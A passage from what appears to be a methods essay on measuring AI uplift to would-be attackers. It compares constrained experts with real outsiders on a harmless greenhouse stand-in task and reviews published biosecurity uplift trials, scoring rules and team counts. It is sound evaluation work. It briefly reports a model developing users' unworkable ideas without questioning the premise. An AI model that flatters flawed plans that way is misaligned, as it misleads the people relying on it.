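The questions an expert asks the AI can convey knowledge even when they contain no technical terms. Suppose the humidity readings jump at certain times of day, and the engineer tells the AI that this happens only while the pump is running. Her statement is true and in ordinary words, so a referee would probably allow it. A plant scientist might instead have described the weather, the watering and the state of the leaves, and received a much less useful reply.

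Expertise also affects which answers she rejects. Suppose the AI writes a program that treats a humidity reading of zero as very dry air and keeps the vents shut. An engineer would suspect a loose cable and ask the AI to check its work, but a plant scientist may run the program unchanged, because outsiders often struggle to judge an AI's work, as the technology staff at IG did. If a constrained expert asks "are you sure?" only when the AI is wrong, she gives the team a way to detect errors that the attacker they are imitating would not have.

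Experts also leak knowledge by skipping dead ends, which is hard to detect. If the AI lists five possible causes of a fault and the engineer's expertise leads her to start with the right one, she can still truthfully log the AI's reply as her source. The log doesn't record the two days that a plant scientist might have spent on the other four. If the exercise measures how long it takes to reach a working system, this may be the largest leak.

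The remaining routes affect stripped teams as well. One is the scenario pack (the task description, equipment and forms that the evaluator hands out). The team can learn that sensors come unplugged from a score sheet with a line for "keeps running when a sensor is unplugged". They can also infer that testing is the hard part from a timetable that sets aside two days for it. To find such hints, the evaluator can ask a few plant scientists outside the study what they would infer about the software from the pack.

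Teammates can pass on knowledge without meaning to. Plant scientists who work beside a constrained engineer see her save a copy of the program before each change and start doing the same, just as visitors to a laser laboratory could copy the metal frame. On a stripped team, the knowledge may come from someone outside the room. After the first day, a participant might go home, complain about the vents to a partner who programs, and come back with the answer.

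A referee can leak knowledge through questions, and a silent observer can leak it through the timing of their notes. If the observer makes a note whenever the team touches the faulty part of the program, the team will soon look there. In Collins's interviews, respondents twice described failing to learn laser-building from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser. This suggests choosing an observer who has never programmed, because they probably have less to give away than a practising engineer. The referee has to know software, so they should work from the log in another room.

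### A simple model of the bias

Leakage can raise the scores of teams both with and without AI, but these increases need not cancel out when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. The following model uses invented numbers to show why.

Suppose success depends on one missing item of software knowledge, such as why the vents keep opening and closing. Leakage supplies the item with probability L, whether or not the team has AI. If leakage does not supply it, a team without AI fails. A team with AI gets the item from the AI with probability a + bL, where a is the AI's chance of supplying it to a real outsider and b is how much leaked knowledge improves the team's use of the AI. Then:

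- Success without AI = L
- Success with AI = L + (1 − L)(a + bL)
- Measured uplift = (1 − L)(a + bL)

Let a be the true uplift for the imitated attacker, L the amount of leakage, and b how much leaked knowledge improves the use of AI. Suppose the measured uplift is (1 − L)(a + bL), which equals a when nothing leaks. Let a = 0.3 and L = 0.2. If leaked knowledge does not improve the use of AI (b = 0), the measured uplift is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, which is too low. If b = 0.8, it is 0.8 × (0.3 + 0.16), or about 0.37, which is too high.

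Multiplying out the formula shows what decides the direction:

measured uplift = a + (b − a)L − bL²

When L is small, the last term hardly matters. Leakage then understates uplift if b is below a, and overstates it if b is above a. Each leak removes some of the cases in which the AI could have made the difference, but it also makes the AI more useful in the cases that remain. The table gives the measured uplift for several amounts of leakage when the true value is 0.30:

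| Leakage L | b = 0 | b = 0.3 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

In the last column the error changes direction at L = 1 − a/b, or about 0.63. Beyond that point, so many teams without AI succeed that there is little left for the AI to add. (The formula applies only while a + bL is no more than 1, since it is a probability.)

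Leakage always inflates the success rate of teams with AI. In the two examples with L = 0.2, the measured rate is 0.44 or 0.57, compared with a true value of 0.30. If full teams always have the missing item, leakage shrinks the expertise gap from 1 to 1 − L, and the share of the gap filled becomes a + bL. The share stays correct at 30% if leakage only hands over the item, but rises to 46% if leakage improves the use of AI with b = 0.8. An evaluator who suspects that the scenario pack gives away answers should therefore report the share as well as the uplift, although the smaller gap makes the share less precise.

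The model also assumes equal leakage with and without AI, which is optimistic for a firewall. An engineer who already knows the answer can steer the AI towards it and log the reply as her source. Without AI, she has to find a web page that contains it. Suppose leakage supplies the item 20% of the time with AI and 10% of the time without. Even with b = 0, the measured uplift is 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34, which is too high instead of too low.

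Scenario packs and referees mostly reveal the item itself, so leakage on stripped teams probably lowers the measured uplift somewhat. A constrained expert's better questions and sharper doubts should raise b, so a firewall is more likely to exaggerate uplift. This is only a guess, because no published uplift study appears to have measured b.

### Checking for leaks

One check is to have raters guess whether each prompt came from a constrained expert or a real outsider, without telling them who wrote it. Suppose the evaluator mixes 100 prompts from constrained engineers with 100 from plant scientists, all about the same step of the task. The raters mark them as follows:

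| Who wrote the prompts | Marked "expert" | Marked "outsider" |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained engineers | 64 | 36 |
| Plant scientists | 40 | 60 |

The raters are right about 124 of 200 prompts, or 62%, which suggests that they can recognize the engineers' prompts. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points if the prompts were independent. But prompts by the same person tend to resemble each other. If ten people in each group wrote ten prompts each, and the correlation between ratings of the same person's prompts is 0.2, the standard error rises to about 5.9 points, which puts the result only about two standard errors above chance.

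The raters marked the engineers' prompts as "expert" 24 percentage points more often than the plant scientists' prompts. This suggests that at least 24% of the engineers' prompts would have to change before the two sets looked alike. The gap may reflect style, such as engineers writing shorter sentences, so it is not an estimate of L. Asking raters to underline what gave each prompt away helps to separate style from software knowledge. A score near 50% would not show that the firewall worked. With the larger standard error, raters who score 52% in this sample might score as much as 64% in the long run. Raters also see only what the engineers asked, so they cannot detect the dead ends the engineers skipped.

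An audit of the log can catch decisions that have no approved source, but not decisions that have one only an engineer would have noticed. An auditor who knows software is also likely to think the choice was obvious, for the reason Fischhoff's third experiment suggests. A better audit is to show the AI's reply to plant scientists outside the study and ask what they would try next. Suppose they pick the right cause first from 20% of the AI's lists, while the engineer did so for seven of ten. At a 20% success rate, a result that good would happen by luck less than once in a thousand times. However, this audit takes extra volunteers, and they see each reply without having worked on the problem that led to it.

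The evaluator can also deliberately include false AI answers that a real outsider would accept, such as the program that treats a reading of zero as dry air. If plant scientists accept eight out of ten such answers and constrained engineers accept three, the engineers are rejecting answers that the attacker would have used. The evaluator has to test the answers on real outsiders first, because an engineer's guess about what would fool a plant scientist has the same bias as her other judgments on their behalf.

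Planted answers have other problems. They change the AI under test, so they belong in separate sessions that do not count towards the uplift estimate. Participants should agree beforehand that they may receive false answers, but this warning may make all of them more suspicious. An expert may also recognise a planted answer, accept it to stay in role, and quietly avoid its consequences later. Planted answers must also be harmless to follow, so the evaluator should use this check only on a harmless task.

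Knowledge tests before and after the exercise work best for the people who are supposed to lack the missing field. If plant scientists know more about software afterwards, they may have learned it from the AI, which is legitimate. The useful questions are about facts that appeared in no AI reply or approved source. Better answers on these point to a leak from a teammate, the scenario pack or a referee, although some people will have guessed correctly. The engineer's scores reveal little because she knows the answers from the start, though a first-day test records what she could leak. No written test will detect habits such as keeping a copy of the last working program.

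Asking the experts how well they kept to the rules is also worthwhile. Fischhoff's students were largely unaware of how much the outcome had influenced them. Traders in the study by Camerer and colleagues judged themselves better when asked to rank the accuracy of their guesses against the others'. Their predicted and actual ranks had correlations of 0.58 and 0.78, but each group had only nine people, who ranked themselves after seeing how they had done. An expert who reports a leak is probably right, but one who reports none may not have noticed it.

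These checks can show that knowledge leaked, but they can't fully correct the estimate. Suppose the measured uplift is 0.24 and the checks suggest that L is about 0.2. The true uplift is then 0.30 if b = 0, but 0.14 if b = 0.8. The evaluator needs results from people who truly lack software skills to find out which is closer.

### Attackers who know a little

Real attackers may also know something outside their own field. A plant scientist, for example, may have taken a programming course at school or shared an office with someone who automated a laboratory. If the exercise imitates an attacker like this, a firewall that leaks a little may be more realistic than one that doesn't leak at all.

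Real attackers do have such scraps of knowledge, as the objection says, and this reduces the bias. Suppose the scraps give an attacker the missing item 10% of the time and help with the AI in the same way as leaked knowledge. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, the true uplift for this attacker is 0.34. An exercise with a firewall leak of L = 0.2 measures 0.37, so the error is about 0.03, compared with 0.07 for an attacker who knows nothing about software.

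But the leaked knowledge may not match the attacker's partial knowledge of other fields. A plant scientist who half-remembers a programming course has gaps and gets some things wrong, whereas a trained engineer usually leaks correct knowledge, and tends to do so when the team needs it. The amount leaked also varies between experts, so two evaluators who imitate the same attacker could get different results. If the attacker is likely to have taken a short programming course, the knowledge profile should include one, and the evaluator should recruit plant scientists who have taken it.

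## Checking the result against people who truly lack the knowledge

An evaluator can find out how much a firewall leaks by also giving part of the task to people who lack the blocked knowledge. In the greenhouse exercise, constrained engineers and plant scientists who cannot program would both attempt one step that needs software, such as finding out why the vents keep opening and closing.

### Running the check

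Both groups get the same equipment, sources and time, and half of each group also gets the same AI system. Everyone starts from an identical greenhouse with the same deliberate fault, so nobody fails because of an earlier mistake. The evaluator compares the two groups' scores, questions and errors.

In the earlier example, the leak checks left open whether a measured uplift of 0.24 meant a true uplift of 0.30 or 0.14. The plant scientists' scores can settle this if enough of them are tested. In that model, they never succeed without AI, so their success rate with it is the true uplift. Out of 60 plant scientists with AI, about 18 should succeed if the true uplift is 0.30 and about 8 if it is 0.14, a difference large enough that chance would seldom make one result look like the other. Out of 20, the expected numbers are 6 and 3, and chance could easily make them indistinguishable.

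If the engineers do better than the plant scientists, their software knowledge has probably leaked, although they may be better at using AI. The third-field task that measures skill with AI can help tell which explanation is right, because leaked knowledge would help the engineers only with the vents.

Engineers may also do worse, because an engineer who is afraid of breaking the rules may refuse to use even knowledge a plant scientist would have, and because keeping the log takes time. The result then understates what the attacker could do.

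Equal scores can hide differences that cancel out. An engineer might, for example, save an hour by skipping dead ends but spend that hour on the log. Comparing the two groups' errors reveals more. A constrained engineer can pretend not to know why the vents flap, but she is unlikely to come up with a plant scientist's mistaken theories, such as a worn-out motor. These theories matter because an AI may accept them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview describes an exercise in which ten PhD-level biologists wrote plans with the model's help. Graders noticed that it sometimes developed a user's unworkable idea without questioning the premise.

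Showing that two groups perform alike takes many people. With 20 in each group and success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 31 percentage points. Narrowing it to 10 points takes about 190 people in each group. For most evaluators, the check can reveal a large leak but cannot rule out a small one. If nearly everyone in both groups fails, their agreement is very weak evidence against a leak, because the step was too hard for leaked knowledge to make a visible difference.

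### Why specialists' guesses are no substitute

Asking specialists how outsiders would do is cheaper than testing outsiders, but the specialists' predictions can be far too high. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) to predict the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The median virologist expected 30% of novices to complete the core tasks with only the internet, and 40% with AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came much closer, with 8% and 16%, and the biosecurity experts fell in between.

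The groups were small, so chance may explain some of the difference between them. But the virologists' error is what the research on hindsight and the curse of knowledge would predict.

The researchers who ran the trial were also too optimistic. After consulting experts and running pilots, they planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. But they underestimated how well novices could keep human cells alive. They expected novices to struggle because people traditionally learn the skill from a mentor, yet more than half of those without AI managed it.

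### Novices in a laboratory

That trial is the largest source of data on what outsiders do in a real laboratory. The research non-profit that ran it gives the success rates for each task in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
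| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus that cannot multiply by itself (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The researchers had chosen the last row as their main measure in advance. Five of 76 people succeeded on this measure without AI, and four of 77 succeeded with AI, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the order. The data are compatible with AI doing anything from cutting the success rate to a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes a very large effect unlikely, but it does not show that AI was useless.

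Results on the smaller steps within tasks give more reason to think AI helped. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the final step of assembling DNA. Active Site's summary counts 17 steps, with the AI group ahead on 16. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the steps are sequential and an early lead in a task tends to carry through to the end. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

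The trial also recorded how real outsiders use AI, so an evaluator can compare their behavior with the logs of constrained experts. Participants wrote 23 prompts a day on average, but 40% never uploaded a picture, even though a photograph can help diagnose a failed experiment. Constrained biologists who photographed every failed culture and asked the AI what had gone wrong would not be behaving like many of these novices. Participants who used the AI more did not do better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

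### How much of the failure was bad advice

Some readers took the trial as confirmation that lacking tacit knowledge keeps novices from succeeding, while others thought the models of 2025 were not good enough. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND that bears on this dispute. The reanalysis concentrates on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and a suitable way to join them before doing any laboratory work. They could make both choices at a computer.

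Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having made the right request. Only 12 succeeded, so it looked as though 44 people had known what to do and failed at the bench. But many had requested several pieces that happened to include the right ones. The reanalysis team found from the laboratory notebooks that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more had used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked. Since 12 of them succeeded, the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%.

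Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 48 failed, and 31 of those 48 had a plan that could not have worked. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have succeeded. That would be 32% of the AI group instead of 16%, compared with 18% of the group without AI. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The figures cover only the AI group, so they do not show whether people with only the internet planned any better.

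The reanalysis makes it hard to argue that tacit knowledge was the whole barrier. Much of what these participants lacked was information that could have been written down, and the models often got it wrong. Practical skill still mattered, since 17 people had a workable plan and failed anyway. The participants also could not recognize the wrong advice, which usually takes experience. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns biosecurity professionals against relying too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. The novices who kept cells alive without AI or a mentor give that warning some support.

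Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. The second improvement could make constrained experts better stand-ins for outsiders, because leaked knowledge adds less to the AI's help if a vague question gets as good an answer as an expert's. Only a new trial can show how much more outsiders achieve with the better advice, but an evaluator should not compare constrained experts using a 2026 model with outsiders who used one from 2025.

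Baselines are hard to keep up to date. Companies released four new frontier models while the $1.9 million trial was running, according to METR (2026), which published lessons from the trial. METR proposes running such trials about every six months and using faster tests in between. An outsider check on a single step is much smaller than a full trial, so an evaluator could repeat it whenever the model changes.

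### Novices at a computer

The results look very different when people only have to answer questions or write code. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, reports a fourfold gain in accuracy. That figure is an odds ratio of 4.16, where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high.

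Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets that both groups attempted. On virology troubleshooting, for example, they scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts and 5% for novices without AI. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison does not show that AI turned novices into experts.

The models often did better by themselves than the novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. Most of the novices (83%) tried to check what the AI told them, but those who deferred to it more tended to do better, which suggests that some may have rejected correct answers. Novices with AI were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time.

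On one set of very hard general questions, novices with AI beat every model working alone. But a few participants had found questions from that set posted in full online, which may have helped them.

On another task, designing a virology procedure, AI made no clear difference. Novices scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Everyone had received the research paper containing the key method, so the AI had less to add, although incomplete instructions and some model refusals also affected the scores. A helpful manual in the greenhouse scenario pack could hide the AI's effect in the same way.

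The size of the overall effect is less certain than one would expect from the number of answers. Ten people without a science background answered the short questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, attempted the longer tasks, usually just one each. This second group is the closest in these studies to a stripped team, because its members knew one useful field but not biology. On one task that combined programming with biology, those with AI scored 78% and those without it scored 17%. Only a few people contributed to each of those scores, because the 47 were divided among several tasks and two conditions.

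### Written plans and practical work

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the small Los Alamos pilot, distinguishes knowledge-based uplift, where AI helps someone describe how to do a task, from what the researchers call "real uplift", where AI raises a person's practical ability enough to do the task competently in a laboratory.

In the researchers' early tests, volunteers asked one version of ChatGPT how to use the laboratory's equipment, and it often told them to press a red button that did not exist. A grader reading those instructions at a desk might have given them full marks. The researchers switched to a different model for the pilot itself. This seemed to solve the problem, but the new model's replies were so long that they slowed people down.

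The pilot was too small to measure either kind of uplift, and one of its totals is in doubt. It reports three successes without AI after two attempts, but the researchers' account of the attempts describes only two, one on the first attempt and one more on the second. If two is correct, the AI group's lead stayed at two people instead of falling to one.

Anthropic ran a trial on written plans with people much closer to the missing field, biologists with PhD-level training but no expertise in biological weapons or defence against them. Each had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for a difficult virology task. Graders checked each procedure for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make it fail.

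| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone, with extra tools | 5 | 4.0 |

The group with Mythos Preview also did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet. Small differences in the table deserve little weight, though. People using Opus 4.5 made fewer errors than people using the newer Opus 4.6, perhaps because they were better biologists or could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. The model alone did about as well as the biologists using it, which suggests their training added little on this task.

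A score of 4.3 is clear progress on paper, but a laboratory that followed these procedures would have failed, because even the best one contained two critical errors. Anthropic adds that there would still be a large gap between having a perfect procedure and carrying it out. Its separate panel of expert testers also had trouble judging the model's help. Several thought it was most useful where the user knew least, but one of them cautioned that people may just fail to notice errors outside their own field. The technology staff in the "GenAI wall" study had the same difficulty with web articles.

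Written and practical tests can therefore produce opposite results for the same generation of AI. The laboratory trial and the Scale AI study both used models from around mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. The laboratory trial found no significant effect on its main measure, while the Scale AI study found that accuracy more than tripled. The studies also differed in their tasks and participants, so the type of test may not explain the whole difference. Still, an evaluator who had run only one of them would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other kind of work.

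In the laboratory trial, the largest gain from AI was in growing cells, which takes careful handling, so AI's help was not limited to thinking tasks. There was no gain in assembling DNA, even though people could make the crucial decisions at a computer. The chat records suggest this was because participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for the cells, but the models often gave them the wrong DNA sequences and materials.

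The outsider check should therefore have the same people do both the diagnosis and the repair. Plant scientists can first write down what they think is wrong with the vents and how they would fix it, and then try to fix it. A correct diagnosis followed by a failed repair points to a lack of practical skill. If the diagnosis is wrong, the evaluator should check whether the AI's replies contained the right answer. If they did and the plant scientist did not use it, better advice alone would not have helped.

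### Students and specialists

Most participants in the laboratory trial were undergraduates, who may differ greatly from a capable specialist in another field. A plant scientist with a doctorate, for example, has spent years finding out why experiments fail, knows how to read a technical manual, and is used to changing one thing at a time. She may know as little about software as a first-year student and still get much further with the same AI.

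The trial gives some support to this objection. Among people without AI, higher scorers on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at growing cells, so general ability mattered. Earlier biology experience made no detectable difference to how much the AI helped, but the trial could hardly have detected one because 84% of participants were in the bottom third of the experience scale. Active Site suggests repeating the study with people at other skill levels, such as PhD students.

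A flat result among students does not rule out a large gain among specialists. Suppose AI doubles the odds of success for everyone. Students who succeed 6% of the time without it would then succeed about 11% of the time, a gain of 5 percentage points that a trial of this size would probably miss. Specialists who start at 40% would reach 57%, a gain of 17 points. Programmers in the Scale AI study also gained a great deal on a task that needed biology, which is another reason not to treat the gain among beginners as an upper limit.

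Testing students could also overstate the uplift specialists get, as novice trials can in general, so the success rates in the outsider check have to come from people who know the held field well.

The objection is weaker for questions and errors in the missing field. Neither a student nor a plant scientist is likely to suspect a loose cable when a humidity sensor reads zero. If constrained engineers ask about cables and no student ever does, the firewall is probably leaking. Published studies can help with this comparison if their participants lack knowledge of the same field. The biology trials are of little use when that field is computer intrusion. A better source is RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), a study for the UK's AI Security Institute of people less skilled than expert offensive researchers.

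An evaluator who can recruit only a few plant scientists should give them the steps on which the constrained engineers did best. Leaked knowledge is most likely to have raised those scores, and they are also the most likely to persuade a reader that AI can replace an engineer.

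## Tasks, scoring, number of teams and cost

The task in a stripped-team or firewall exercise has to require the team to combine knowledge from the two fields, and the scoring has to measure whether the team did so.

### A task that needs both fields

For each step in the missing field, the evaluator can ask what a team would do if it skipped that step. In the greenhouse, somebody would probably open the vents by hand, so the rules might keep everyone out from Friday evening to Monday morning, while a heater comes on at an hour the teams don't know in advance. The task also has to require knowledge of the held field. If the organisers hand out the ideal temperature and humidity, anyone who can program could finish the job.

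At least one step should need both kinds of knowledge at once, as the control rules do. Splitting such a step into two worksheets would make marking easier, but it would remove the step that matters most in a cross-domain exercise. Hong and colleagues did divide their laboratory workflow into separate tasks, and they acknowledge that nobody had to combine them. That was reasonable in a trial of novices, since an early failure would otherwise have kept most people from reaching the later tasks.

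A pilot shows whether the task works. Two full teams without AI should be able to finish it, and two stripped teams without AI should get stuck at the software. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using AI agents as extra pilot participants. Telling an agent to bring in the crop with as little programming as possible is a cheap way to find loopholes, though it may miss some that people would find. Pilots also help set pass marks. Hong and colleagues had to add an easier mark for their pipetting task on the second day. After the trial, but before they knew who was in which arm, they lowered the mark for another task to a fifth of its original level.

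When the real task is dangerous, the evaluator needs a harmless stand-in with the same structure. It should have about as many steps as the real task, with the missing knowledge at similar points. Mistakes should take about as long to show, and the team should be able to make about as many attempts. Building the stand-in requires none of the dangerous content.

A stand-in still limits what the evaluator can claim. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what an AI safety evaluation measured and which claims that supports. For example, a model that spots errors planted in published laboratory protocols may not be able to help someone whose own experiment has failed. The greenhouse task has a similar weakness. Much has been written about vent controllers, so an AI may answer questions about them better than questions about a rare and sensitive subject, and it has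 no reason to refuse them. Both differences would make uplift look larger than on the real task. Using two or three stand-ins from different subjects would show how much the result depends on the choice of stand-in.

### When a team avoids the missing field

In RAND's exercise, the highest-scoring ordinary cell owed its score partly to outsourcing. According to Mouton and colleagues, it passed some of the harder biology to outsiders and spent the time it saved on an inventive operational plan. It scored 5.50 for biology and 4.75 for operations, while the internet-only cell in the same scenario scored 5.75 and 3.25.

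A greenhouse team could buy a ready-made climate controller, or redesign the job by choosing a crop that tolerates damp air and hardly needs the vents. The purchase counts as a success if the attacker in the profile has the money and could place the order without attracting attention, and an evaluator who bans it in that case will underestimate the danger. But it is not evidence that AI supplied the missing software knowledge.

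The evaluator should therefore record two outcomes, success by any route and success with the team's own software. Suppose 20 stripped teams in each arm end up like this:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Built a controller that worked | 4 | 9 |
| Bought a controller that worked | 6 | 3 |
| Failed | 10 | 8 |

AI raises success with the team's own software from 20% to 45%, but success by any route only from 50% to 60%. Much of its effect is to let teams build software they could otherwise buy. That matters much more if sellers of the dangerous equivalent check their customers.

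The nine teams that bought a controller should stay in the analysis. AI seems to have affected which teams bought one, so dropping them after seeing the results would make the two arms no longer comparable. If the attacker could not buy a controller, the rules should forbid it from the start.

### Combining the scores

An exercise that covers two fields produces at least two scores for each team. The evaluator can report them separately, combine them into an average, take the lower one, or ask only whether the whole chain worked. On a scale from 1 to 9, with a pass mark of 6 in both fields, the rules give these results:

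| Plant care | Software | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | Fail |
| 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 2 | Fail |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 5.7 | 4 | Fail |
| 8 | 6 | 7 | 6.9 | 6 | Pass |

The first row is a typical stripped team. Its arithmetic mean is (8 + 2) / 2 = 5, which is high for a greenhouse that doesn't run. The geometric mean is √(8 × 2) = 4, and the minimum is 2.

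RAND used the geometric mean because an attack needs both halves to work. Mouton and colleagues compare a plan that scores 3 in both fields with one that scores 5 in one and 1 in the other, and they consider the balanced plan more worrying. Both plans have an arithmetic mean of 3, but the geometric mean is 3.0 for the balanced plan and 2.2 for the other.

The geometric mean also gives more credit for improving the weaker field. In the table, raising software from 2 to 4 adds 1.7 points, while raising plant care from 8 to 9 adds 0.2. This suits a stripped-team exercise, where AI is supposed to supply the weaker field. But on a scale that starts at 1, the rule is too lenient toward the lowest scores. A team with perfect plant care and useless software gets √(9 × 1) = 3, the same as a team whose plant care and software are both poor but partly working.

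Using the lower of the two field marks as the team's score avoids that problem, but it ignores any gain in the stronger field and tends to underrate balanced teams because of random error. If a team's true score is 5 in both fields and each mark has a random error of about one point, the lower mark will average about 4.4.

A single pass-or-fail score for the whole chain is the measure closest to the harm and the easiest to explain, but it discards the most information. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of the people without AI completed the core tasks. A trial would need about 320 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The researchers also set a partial target for each task in advance, but these targets came so late in the work that they barely separated people who had made a good start from people who had made none, so partial credit should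 begin with the first step.

For most exercises, the software score is the best direct measure of cross-domain uplift, and the geometric mean is a reasonable measure of how dangerous the team has become. The evaluator should name one as the main outcome before the study.

Neither score measures whether the parts of a plan from different fields fit together. RAND's adjudicators each judged either biology or operations. One cell received 4.50 for operations, among the best marks in the exercise, although Mouton and colleagues say it had based that part of its plan on wrong biological assumptions. The same could happen if an engineer and a plant scientist marked a greenhouse project separately. The engineer might approve a program that keeps the humidity at the level the team set, and the plant scientist might approve the growing plan, without either checking whether the program uses the night-time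 humidity limit that the seedlings need.

Someone who knows both fields, or two specialists working together, should separately score how well each team combined them. Much of that score can come from a test instead of an opinion. The evaluator can run every team's program in the same simulated greenhouse through a damp night, a heat wave and a sensor failure, and count how often the plants would have survived.

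### Adjudicators who do not know the arm

An adjudicator who knows that a team had AI may look harder for signs of brilliance or nonsense. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises evaluators to remove identifying data from the work, shuffle it, and give it to graders who have no other part in the study. In the study by Hong and colleagues, participants submitted samples under code names, two couriers who took no part in scoring collected them, and staff tested samples from both arms in mixed batches.

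Hiding each team's arm from the adjudicators is harder with written plans, because an AI's writing style can reveal it. The evaluator can have every team fill in the same short form, then ask the adjudicators to guess each team's arm. If they guess well, the evaluator should rely more on the crop yield and the simulated tests, which don't depend on prose.

Adjudicators also disagree. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 148 three-person student teams to five schedules of access to an AI during a product-design task. Four experts who did not know the schedules rated the proposals. Their agreement was 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while *Principles and Guidelines* suggests a minimum such as 0.70. This kind of disagreement makes real differences harder to detect, though it does not favour either arm. If the real differences between teams stayed the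 same, raising agreement from 0.44 to 0.70 would cut the number of teams needed by about 37%. Averaging the ratings of about twelve such experts instead of four would achieve this, and may well cost less than recruiting the extra teams.

The same experiment shows how much a small scoring choice can matter. Teams that got the AI only after the brainstorming stage submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, but the proposals were not detectably better. Huang and colleagues found that a credit of 0.1 points per proposal was enough to put these teams ahead. A greenhouse score that rewards long plans or extra features could produce uplift in the same way.

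Replacing human adjudicators with AI would be cheaper, but when Huang and colleagues tried a panel of ten language models, it detected the benefit of having AI and missed one of their main results, the disadvantage of getting it late. An evaluator could use AI for a first pass and have people check a random sample from each arm.

### How many teams

The evaluator has to count teams, not people, because the members of a team share one greenhouse and one score. Thirteen teams of three people give 13 results, not 39. The number of teams needed in each arm is roughly

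n = 15.7 × (SD / difference)²

SD is the standard deviation, the typical distance of a team's score from the average of its arm. The difference is the smallest uplift the evaluator wants to detect. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 2 accounts for chance error in both arms, 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of the chosen size (80% power).

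RAND's 12 ordinary cells are the best available guide to the SD. Their published scores have a pooled SD of about 0.9 within arms, so detecting a one-point difference takes 15.7 × 0.81, or about 13 teams in each arm (14 by an exact calculation for such small groups). But 12 cells are too few to measure an SD well. The true value could plausibly be from 0.6 to 1.6, which would require 6 to 41 teams in each arm. Part of the spread came from RAND's use of four scenarios of unequal difficulty. Comparing cells only within the same scenario lowers the SD to about 0.7 and the requirement to about 8 teams in each arm, which is a good reason to give every team the same task.

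RAND had four cells without AI and eight with it. By the formula, an exercise of that size would detect a true difference of one point less than half the time and would need a difference of about 1.5 points for 80% power, although Mouton and colleagues write that it was enough to detect about one point. Detecting the 0.22 points they observed would take more than 260 cells in each arm by the formula, whereas they estimate that ten times as many cells as they had could have been enough.

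A stricter limit on false alarms would raise the number of teams further. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about what AI causes, which would take 22 teams in each arm. That makes sense for a company that wants to advertise a productivity gain, but it is doubtful for a safety test, where missing a dangerous uplift is usually worse than a false alarm. With 13 teams in each arm, the stricter limit would lower the chance of detecting a real one-point uplift from 80% to about 50%. It would be better to keep the 5% limit and report the whole range of uplifts that fit the data, which with 13 teams in each arm extends about 0.7 points either side of the estimate.

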